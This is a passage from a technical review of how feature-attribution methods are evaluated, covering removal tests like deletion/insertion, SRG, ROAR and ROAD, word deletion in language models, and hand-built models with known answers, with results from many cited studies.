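Removing one pixel at a time takes about 50,000 model runs for a typical image, and neighbouring pixels are so similar that removing one loses little information. Most evaluators therefore remove patches or fixed percentages. Larger batches need fewer runs, but the order of features within each batch then has no effect on the score. Even with 100 patches per image, Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to test two configurations. Stopping early saves more time and concentrates the test on the features that the attribution ranks highest. *Explanation-based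 Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. Areas from studies with different limits are not comparable.

Replacing removed features with a constant colour takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it leaves features of that colour unchanged. Samek and colleagues used random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, the mean colour and blur to avoid relying on a single choice. More elaborate options are to fill the gaps with a generative model or to retrain the classifier on images with features removed.

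The shape of the curve depends on whether the score is a probability or a logit. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a logit of 10 and "car" a logit of 0, so the probability of "horse" is 0.99995. Removing features that contribute half of this lead lowers the horse logit to 5 but the probability only to 0.993, which would barely show on a probability curve. The probability can also fall because another class's logit rises, even when the evidence for "horse" is intact. But probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a few images with very large logits cannot dominate the average, and users usually see the probability rather than the logit.

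For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* counts how often the decision flips instead of measuring changes in probability. One of the methods being compared scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word is zeroed out, which would give it a built-in advantage in a test based on changes in probability. Counting flips reduces that advantage, but it misses any loss of confidence too small to change the decision.

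An evaluator must also decide whether to rank features by their signed attributions or by their absolute size. For the approved applicant, Shapley values with a zero baseline are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Signed ranking gives the order 1, 2, 3, and absolute ranking gives 3, 1, 2. With zeros as the replacement, the same attribution therefore scores either 0.33 or 1, the best and worst results in the table. Signed ranking is the natural choice if a positive value means support for the predicted class, since removing the top-ranked features is supposed to lower the score. It is less natural for plain gradients, because a negative gradient means that brightening a pixel would lower the score, which does not imply that removing the pixel would raise it.

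The area depends only on the order of the features, so it cannot detect attributions of the wrong size. Multiplying the top attribution by 100 leaves the result unchanged. Correlation measures, such as Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, use the values. They suit attributions that someone will read as amounts, but they unfairly penalize methods that produce only a ranking, such as the one Møller and colleagues propose.

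An area means little without a control, whatever the settings. Samek and colleagues found that gradient heat maps did worse than a random order on SUN397, a set of scene photographs. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and on test images from that collection the gradients initially beat the random order. *Look at the Variance!* reports a similar failure for occlusion on one network, with an insertion score of 0.154 against 0.233 for a random ranking. An edge detector is a stricter control because it ignores the model, as a random ranking does, but tends to pick out objects.

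### Forty set-ups, 23 rankings

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much these choices matter. They combined five ways of filling in removed features, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank the same attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet images. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential features were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first.

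The rankings differed even on which method came first. Each cell of the table lists three methods from best to worst, with the gaps filled either with content from a random training image or by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Gaps filled with | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
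| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Blücher and colleagues introduced the reference-out-of-model-scope score, R. They remove patches in random order and record the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. R is the average area under the resulting curve, which is the area that a random control gets. A high R means that the model still gives the original class a high probability on the altered images, which they take as a sign that its output on those images is reliable.

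The diffusion model gave the highest R, and the random training images gave a low one. People cannot judge this by eye. When the mean colour filled the gaps, the standard ResNet-50 soon stopped recognising the original class, but a version trained with a more elaborate procedure still recognised it confidently in heavily masked images, apparently because it had learned to ignore blank patches.

R measures how much of the original information the model can still use, so a high R can mean either that the filling is realistic or that it is ineffective. For the loan classifier, R is 0.67 with zeros, 0.69 with random values and 1 with ones. The ones get a perfect score because they remove nothing.

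R also limits how well any attribution can do. Let MIF and LIF be the areas under the curve when the most and least influential features go first. A good attribution has a low MIF and a high LIF, and its gains over a random order are

most-relevant gain = R − MIF

least-relevant gain = LIF − R

The areas lie between 0 and 1, so the first gain cannot exceed R and the second cannot exceed 1 − R. When R is low, a random order already destroys the prediction quickly, which leaves little room for most-influential-first removal to separate good methods from bad ones. Least-influential-first removal is limited in the same way when R is high. The table above fits this explanation, since the two cells with more room (diffusion with the most influential first, and training images with the least influential first) contain the same ranking.

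The symmetric relevance gain adds the two gains together:

SRG = (LIF − R) + (R − MIF) = LIF − MIF

R cancels, and a random ranking scores zero on average. To compute SRG, an evaluator runs the removal test twice with the same replacement, once in each direction, and subtracts one area from the other. For the loan classifier, the reverse of 1, 2, 3 has the same scores as 3, 1, 2, because income and savings play the same role. The SRG of the order 1, 2, 3 is therefore 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 with zeros and 0.85 − 0.52 = 0.33 with random values. With ones it is 0, so combining the two directions does not help when the replacement changes nothing.

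Across the 40 set-ups, SRG reduced the number of distinct rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains.

In a benchmark that used SRG and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same filling and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. Using the same filling as the test helps a method, although here Shapley values scored highest with either filling. Switching from signed to absolute values raised one gradient-based method's score from 0.05 to 0.19.

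Later results are less encouraging. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) computed SRG for 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements, using 14,000 explanations of a related network. The SRG rankings of the methods depended on the replacement as much as the deletion and insertion rankings did. The paper attributes the earlier agreement to a lack of replacements that remove a lot of information. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which also combines both removal orders, reports that its method beat its main rival on both models tested with mean-colour replacement, but not consistently with blur.

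Møller and colleagues found more stable rankings in a smaller test. Three methods kept the same order whether the removed features were replaced with noise, zeros or blur, although the top method's lead over RISE shrank from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Changing the classifier had a larger effect and reversed the order of RISE and Integrated Gradients. RISE scored 0.568 to Integrated Gradients' 0.397 on ResNet-50, but 0.336 to 0.456 on a vision transformer.

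SRG therefore removes one cause of disagreement, which is that replacements differ in how much damage they do on average. The score still depends on which features a replacement damages. For example, filling with black leaves black pixels unchanged. SRG is a better default than either removal order alone, but an evaluator should still repeat the test with several replacements, including at least one that removes a lot of information.

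### Fifteen methods compared in 2026

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested whether Integrated Gradients improves when an image generator supplies its baseline and a curved path from that baseline to the input. They compared 15 methods on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using 1,000 images from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all correctly classified.

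Each attribution explained the logit of the correct class, and the test tracked that class's probability over 100 steps. The test ranked pixels by their signed attributions, summed over the three colour channels. Deletion and insertion both used the dataset's mean colour for missing pixels, so insertion minus deletion equals SRG. The last column below gives this difference, computed from the average insertion and deletion scores over the six combinations of dataset and classifier.

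| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gaussian IG, 16 baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.368 |
| Flow-IG, path from an image generator | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.199 |
| Expected Gradients, baselines from the dataset | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.198 |
| Input × gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.094 |
| Gradient, absolute | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.013 |
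| Gradient, signed | 0.254 | 0.244 | −0.009 |

Kavak and Wachinger's own method scores best. It averages Integrated Gradients over 16 random-noise baselines and needs no image generator. It uses about 16 times as many gradient computations as ordinary Integrated Gradients, but the extra computation does not explain the whole improvement, since a single noise baseline already gives an SRG of 0.22.

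Part of the lead may come from the test itself. Kavak and Wachinger chose the mean colour as the replacement so that it would differ from the black baseline of the older methods. But their noise is centred on mid-grey, close to ImageNet's mean colour, and Blücher and colleagues' results suggest that such a match can raise a method's score. Repeating the comparison with a replacement far from grey would show how much the match matters.

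The deletion and insertion tests rank the methods differently. The absolute gradient has the worst deletion score in the table, yet it beats the generator-based method on insertion. The generator-based method and Expected Gradients each beat the other on one test, and their SRG scores are almost equal. The table doesn't include a random ranking, but a random order would have an average SRG of zero. By that standard, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is barely better than chance here, and the signed gradient is slightly worse.

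The raw areas also depend heavily on the classifier. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored lower with ResNet-50 than with the transformer on both deletion (0.123 against 0.344), where lower is better, and insertion (0.126 against 0.368), where higher is better. These scores therefore don't show that it explains ResNet-50 better. The areas are useful for comparing methods on the same classifier, but not for comparing classifiers.

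Kavak and Wachinger also measured faithfulness correlation, removing random sets of about 5% of the input values. Their method again came first, but its correlation was only 0.21, and the next best was 0.08. All the correlations may be low because removing different random sets of scattered pixels tends to have similar effects. Even so, the evidence for reading the attributions as amounts is much weaker than the evidence for using them to rank pixels.

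## Separating lost information from damaged inputs

In a removal test, a score can fall because the model has lost evidence or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows the second effect on a photograph of a flatworm. Blacking out patches of the photograph led a ResNet-50 classifier to predict labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", whether the patches were the most relevant, the least relevant or random ones, because the classifier treated the pattern of black squares as evidence.

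Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to about 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there.

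### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
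4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five classifiers at each level and averaging their accuracies.
5. Do the same for a random order and for a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better attribution. To check the test, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

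xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

The coefficient aᵢ is zero for the last twelve features. The noise η is common to all the features, and εᵢ is separate noise for each one. The worst possible ranking removes the twelve uninformative features first. When features were removed in this order without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all twelve were gone, at 75% removal.

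The check also shows that the two tests measure different things. A least-squares model uses the twelve features because they contain η, which helps it cancel the noise in the first four. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. Replacing them with a constant leaves the noise in place, so the original model fails. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly identifies the features that carry information about the label, while the test without retraining shows that this particular model also depends on the others.

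Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird pictures. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) did worse than a random order on all three at every level of removal, and they did no better than the edge detector. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

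SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random either. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy attribution before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy attributions. Squaring without averaging raised the simple methods only slightly above random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two variants did so well, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

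ROAR evaluates a retrained model, not the one that the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that the result is still meaningful. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, either the removed pixels were not useful to the original model or other pixels carry the same information.

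That second possibility is a serious limitation. Suppose a table lists each applicant's income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. An attribution that identifies the dollar column is correct, but a model retrained without that column will use the euro column and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, since a sudden drop in accuracy at a later level would reveal the redundancy, though not which column the original model used.

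Partial overlap causes a similar problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) considers two images from different classes that differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy drops only when both are removed. The attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) therefore get the same score, although only the first matches the differences. The paper's alternative shifts each image gradually in the direction opposite to its attribution vector, uses a diffusion model to make the result realistic again, and then retrains. This method uses the attribution's values as well as the order in which it ranks the pixels, but it needs an image generator that suits the data.

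### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also creates a problem, because the retrained model can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes the pixels there. The retrained model can then tell which side the object was on from the position of the removed pixels. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

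Rong and colleagues describe the leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side governs how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is what the evaluator wants to measure, the information that the filled image adds once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information that the mask adds once the filled image is known. With a constant filling colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the information leaked through the mask's shape.

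To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This method also ranked last of four when ROAR removed the most relevant pixels first. Leakage may explain part of SmoothGrad's poor result in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

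Their remedy, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the filled pixels hard to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their averages depend on one another, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a model cannot learn to spot exact averages.

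The new filling made the results far more consistent. The table gives rank correlations across eight attribution methods.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
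| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now barely changed the rankings, Rong and colleagues dropped it. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. The second row probably improved because the filled images look less damaged. Filling from neighbouring pixels can also restore some of the content that the test was meant to remove. Leakage cannot be the whole explanation for the improvement, because a model that is not retrained cannot learn what the masks mean.

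### Why blurry maps score well

Both tests are also biased toward blurred attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps without using the image or the model. Such blurring cannot add information about the model, by the data processing inequality. They ran 81 comparisons, covering three image collections, nine kinds of map including controls, and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78.

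The reason seems to be the shape of the removed region. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses the model. The table shows accuracy after retraining; lower accuracy counts as better.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
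| Random pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| One random block | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show almost the same thing, while removing a block can take away a whole object, such as a bird. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the masks was closely related to ROAR accuracy, with R² between 0.82 and 0.95 depending on the dataset and the level of removal. Grad-CAM was an exception to the effect of blurring, which changed its maps little because they are already coarse.

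Song and colleagues also constructed a two-feature example in which an attribution scores better after losing all its information about the model. The inputs X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, and the label equals X₁. A variable Z, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability, stands for the feature the model treats as important. The attribution is (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2, so it reveals Z. ROAR removes the higher-ranked feature. When Z = 1, this leaves only X₂, which has no information about the label. When Z = 2, it leaves X₁, which equals the label. A retrained model can therefore be right 75% of the time on average.

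We now replace each attribution (A₁, A₂) with (A₁ + A₂, A₁ + A₂ − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The sum is always 3, so the result is always (3, 3 − ε) and no longer depends on Z. ROAR then removes X₁ every time, and a retrained model does no better than chance, at 50% accuracy. The score improves because the attribution now gives the highest value to the feature that predicts the label, regardless of which features the model uses.

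The blurring result alone is weak evidence against ROAR, because averaging out random noise can also improve a noisy ranking without adding information. The block experiment is stronger evidence, since a random block contains no information about the model for blurring to bring out. It also changes how to interpret ROAR's successes, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, which scores well under ROAR, and a control of scattered random pixels is too easy to beat. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks along with the scores. It would be fairer still to compare each attribution with a control made of random patches that are about as smooth.

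### Models that accept missing patches

Another remedy is to use a model that accepts incomplete images. Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them as a set, with a position attached to each, so an evaluator can leave patches out instead of painting over them. This isn't possible with a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, because it needs a complete grid of pixels.

Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches by removing 16 × 16 patches from ImageNet photographs. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same when patches were missing, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

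This difference determines whether we can learn anything about an attribution from a removal test. Jain and colleagues tested four patch rankings on each model: its own LIME explanation, the LIME explanation of a copy trained from a different random start, the LIME explanation of the other architecture, and a random order. On ResNet-50, removing the top patches changed the prediction about equally often for all four. On the transformer, the model's own explanation did best, followed by that of its copy. But LIME also works by switching patches off, so the ResNet-50 result could mean that its explanations were poor, that the test was too crude to distinguish good ones from bad, or both.

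Training can also make a convolutional network tolerate missing patches. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches removed, its predictions became much more stable. The same training made little difference to the transformer. EVAL-X, an earlier method that Park and colleagues describe, similarly scores attributions with a substitute model trained on randomly masked images. Random masks are unrelated to the class, so training on them shouldn't teach the model to predict the class from a mask's shape. The same substitute model can also evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires training new models for each.

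F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing it, so it tests a substitute for the original model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *ICE* that such a test shows how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood those inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model in use. This objection is weaker if the organisation trains the model from the start on inputs with random gaps and then deploys that same model.

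### Adversarial replacement

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, replace features with misleading values instead of neutral ones. Their method first makes an adversarial copy of the input, a version with small changes calculated to make the model wrong. Starting from a slightly noisy version of the input, it takes ten steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, keeping every change within a limit ε. Hsieh and colleagues set ε just high enough for the complete adversarial copy to bring accuracy down to about chance. The test then copies values from this version into the selected features:

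x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_adv

Here M is 1 for the selected features and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The test replaces up to half the features, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. The score is the average accuracy in the first order minus the average accuracy in the second, divided by the drop in accuracy from replacing every feature. It resembles the symmetric relevance gain, but uses accuracy. A random attribution should score about zero, which provides a check on the replacement method.

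Hsieh and colleagues compared adversarial values, zeros and an extended form of ROAD's interpolation on images, sound recordings and brain signals. The choice among them can matter a lot, as it did for spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time.

| Replacement | Gradient, signed | SmoothGrad, absolute | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial values | 0.003 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| Interpolation | 0.657 | 0.374 | 0.088 |
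| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.241 | 0.002 |

The signed gradient is the best method in the whole comparison under interpolation, but it is barely distinguishable from random under adversarial values. Interpolation is biased, since it gives even a random order a score of 0.088, but this bias is much too small to explain a gap of 0.65.

Adversarial replacement also gave the most consistent rankings between the two removal orders in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and feature type, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. The advantage of adversarial replacement was clearest for sound and brain signals. On ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent for all three networks, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61.

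Although the test is consistent, it probably favours attributions that measure the size of the gradient, because the adversarial copy is made using the model's own gradients. Such methods ranked first for both types of sound data and for two of the three types of brain-signal features. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient scores best when an infidelity test makes tiny changes to single features, which is another reason to suspect this bias. The adversarial copy is also a damaged input in its own way, since it contains patterns that rarely occur in ordinary data. The method shows where the model is easy to mislead, which is not quite the same as showing which features it uses as evidence.

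### Removing words from language models

Deleting words from a text input changes its length and grammar, so many implementations substitute a neutral token instead, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Basu and Chakraborty show how much the choice between deleting and replacing words can matter. A model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty input 0.50. The attribution identifies "gorgeous" and "seductive" as important. When the other words are deleted, the probability is 0.72, so these two words retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. When the other words are replaced with words from other reviews, the probability is 0.61 and the two words retain 39%. To interpret such figures, Basu and Chakraborty compare the identified words with 50 random sets of the same size. The identified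 words retain more of the signal than 92% of the random sets under deletion and 68% under replacement.

The comparison covered seven language models and four English datasets. The gap was largest when a Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention weights beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, scores were usually higher under replacement, perhaps because deleting most of a long text damages it more than filling it with unrelated words. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random words. Most of these used gradients, which tended to highlight function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

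Neither operation produces natural text. Replacement, for instance, turns the example into "gorgeous a seductive an". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a separate generator to rewrite the text so that it still reads naturally. Results were strongly consistent across generators, but not across other ways of replacing words. The choice of replacement method matters most for general-purpose models that have not been fine-tuned on the task.

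When a model writes text instead of choosing a label, the evaluator also needs a score for a whole passage. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) keeps the original output y₁, …, yₙ fixed and measures how probable it remains when the input X changes:

f(X) = exp( (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

This is the geometric mean of the output tokens' probabilities, which makes long and short passages comparable. Each token's probability also depends on the earlier output, which can reveal much of what the deleted input contained. Once a person's profession appears in the output, for instance, the next words are easy to predict without the prompt.

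*Tracing the Evidence* then rescales the deletion curve to run from 1 to 0 and replaces each value with the lowest one so far, so the curve never rises. This removes jitter but also hides real recoveries, such as the loan classifier's return to approval when the last feature becomes zero.

Knowledge stored in the model also makes deletion tests harder to interpret. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) evaluated attributions on generated biographies and found that deleting the sentences they identified had a limited effect for every method tested. A model can write a plausible biography from memory, so a small effect may mean either that the attribution identified the wrong sentences or that the model did not need any of them.

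Some tests remove words at random instead of deleting a fixed set. The Soft-NC and Soft-NS measures scale each word's attribution to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, keeps each word with that probability and sets the internal vectors of the other words to zero. Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, removes each word with that probability instead. Both measure how much the model's distribution over next tokens changes.

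This makes the result depend on the average attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that, on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores then beat every established method on Soft-NS. The corrected measures, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raise every attribution sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average equals a common target π:

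(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Suppose one method gives three words the attributions (0.81, 0.25, 0.04) and another gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). The first keeps 1.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.6, although they rank the words identically. For a target of π = 1.6/3, the first method needs α = 1/2, which takes the square root of each value and gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). The second needs α = 1, which leaves its values unchanged. The two methods now get the same score, so the difference in the original test came entirely from how many words they kept.

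The evaluation repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. With the amount of text equalised, all eight methods beat random scores on average in the test that keeps words, for both a Llama and a Mistral model. In the test that removes words, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on Llama and tied with Integrated Gradients on Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only for targets above 0.5. Either the models need a lot of context to do the task, or the attributions put the most important words in the wrong order. The inputs are still damaged after the correction, since a word with a zero vector is unlike normal text.

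### Steering a model's internal features

An evaluator can also leave the text intact and intervene inside the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The test therefore used these internal features instead of words.

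They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. They then steered GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time, and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP value had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the size of this effect for a linear probe, and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect. For the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with each other much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that their scores reflected what drives GPT-2.

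Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which stands out.

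Averaging partly explains the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activity there and its average activity. These differences nearly cancel when averaged over many sentences, so the sign of the average is mostly chance. SHAP values for single sentences better predicted the direction of the effect of switching off an active feature, but the correlation was only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

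SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, but the experiment compared them with effects on GPT-2. A probe can predict sentiment from features that GPT-2 barely uses when choosing its next word, so those figures do not show that the SHAP values were wrong about the probe. Measuring how the same interventions change the probe's output would separate errors in the attribution from differences between the two models.

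## Testing on cases where the right answer is known

A removal test alters the input, so the alteration could always be the cause of an odd result. Evaluators can avoid this problem by leaving the input alone and using a case where they already know which features matter. They can write the model by hand, generate the data, or plant a cue in real data and make sure the model uses it. Some of these methods establish the right answer much more reliably than others.

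### Models written by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network follows one known rule. In one network, a yes-or-no feature cancels a continuous one. A hospital model might need such a rule because a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Another network computes OR, which is true if at least one input is true. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

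| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

Knowing the rule helps trace some of these errors to their causes. In the hand-built cancelling network, the cancellation makes a hidden layer's gradient zero, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features. The trained networks probably spread the cancellation over many neurons, which would explain their smaller error. Kernel SHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them looks like estimation error. Too few samples is a likelier cause of Kernel SHAP's poor results than its linear model, which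 Lee and colleagues blame, because that model recovers the exact values when it is fitted to every subset of features.

A hand-built model can also expose faulty code. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline, had an average error of 62.9 on a network in which some features cannot affect the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a popular software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

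As the loan classifier showed, knowing a model completely does not determine what the attributions should be. Lee and colleagues computed their expected values by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, so a method can fail their test because it follows another convention. An answer key is safer if it lists only features that don't matter. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but that both would be plainly wrong if they highlighted features the model ignores.

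### Object outlines and mosaics

For photographs, the known answer is usually an outline or box that annotators have drawn around the object. In the pointing game, an attribution succeeds if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the object. Other localisation tests divide the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline by the total area the two cover. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, explain why these scores mislead. A method that always picks the centre of the picture does well in the pointing game. The overlap measure penalises a map that highlights only part of the object, even if the model uses only that part. For example, if a model uses only a dog's head, and the head fills a fifth of the dog's outline, a perfect map scores 0.2.

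A more basic problem is that the model may use the background. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label a picture of empty green hills as a herd of sheep. A faithful attribution for the sheep picture would highlight the hills and so score poorly on a localisation test. Using the background isn't always a fault, since grass does make a cow more likely.

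Mosaics avoid part of this problem. The evaluator tiles photographs of different classes into one image, as in the 2 × 2 grids used by the metrics that Fresz and colleagues proposed in 2024, and explains the classifier's score for one class. If that class is "cat", attribution anywhere in the cat photograph counts as correct, even on the sofa behind the cat. A mosaic can therefore test whether a method separates the classes, but not whether it finds the right part of a photograph. The scoring still assumes that the other photographs contain no evidence for "cat". If the classifier was trained on single photographs, a grid is also unlike its training data.

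### Generated images

Generating the images gives the evaluator control over the background as well. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-drawn scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The drawing software records which pixels belong to the sphere, and the explanation should highlight those pixels. The correct pixels change with the question, so an edge detector, which ignores the question, should do poorly.

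The main score is the share of the attribution that falls on the right object:

mass accuracy = (sum of attributions inside the key) / (sum of attributions over the whole image)

The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 single-object questions correctly, and the table covers only correct answers.

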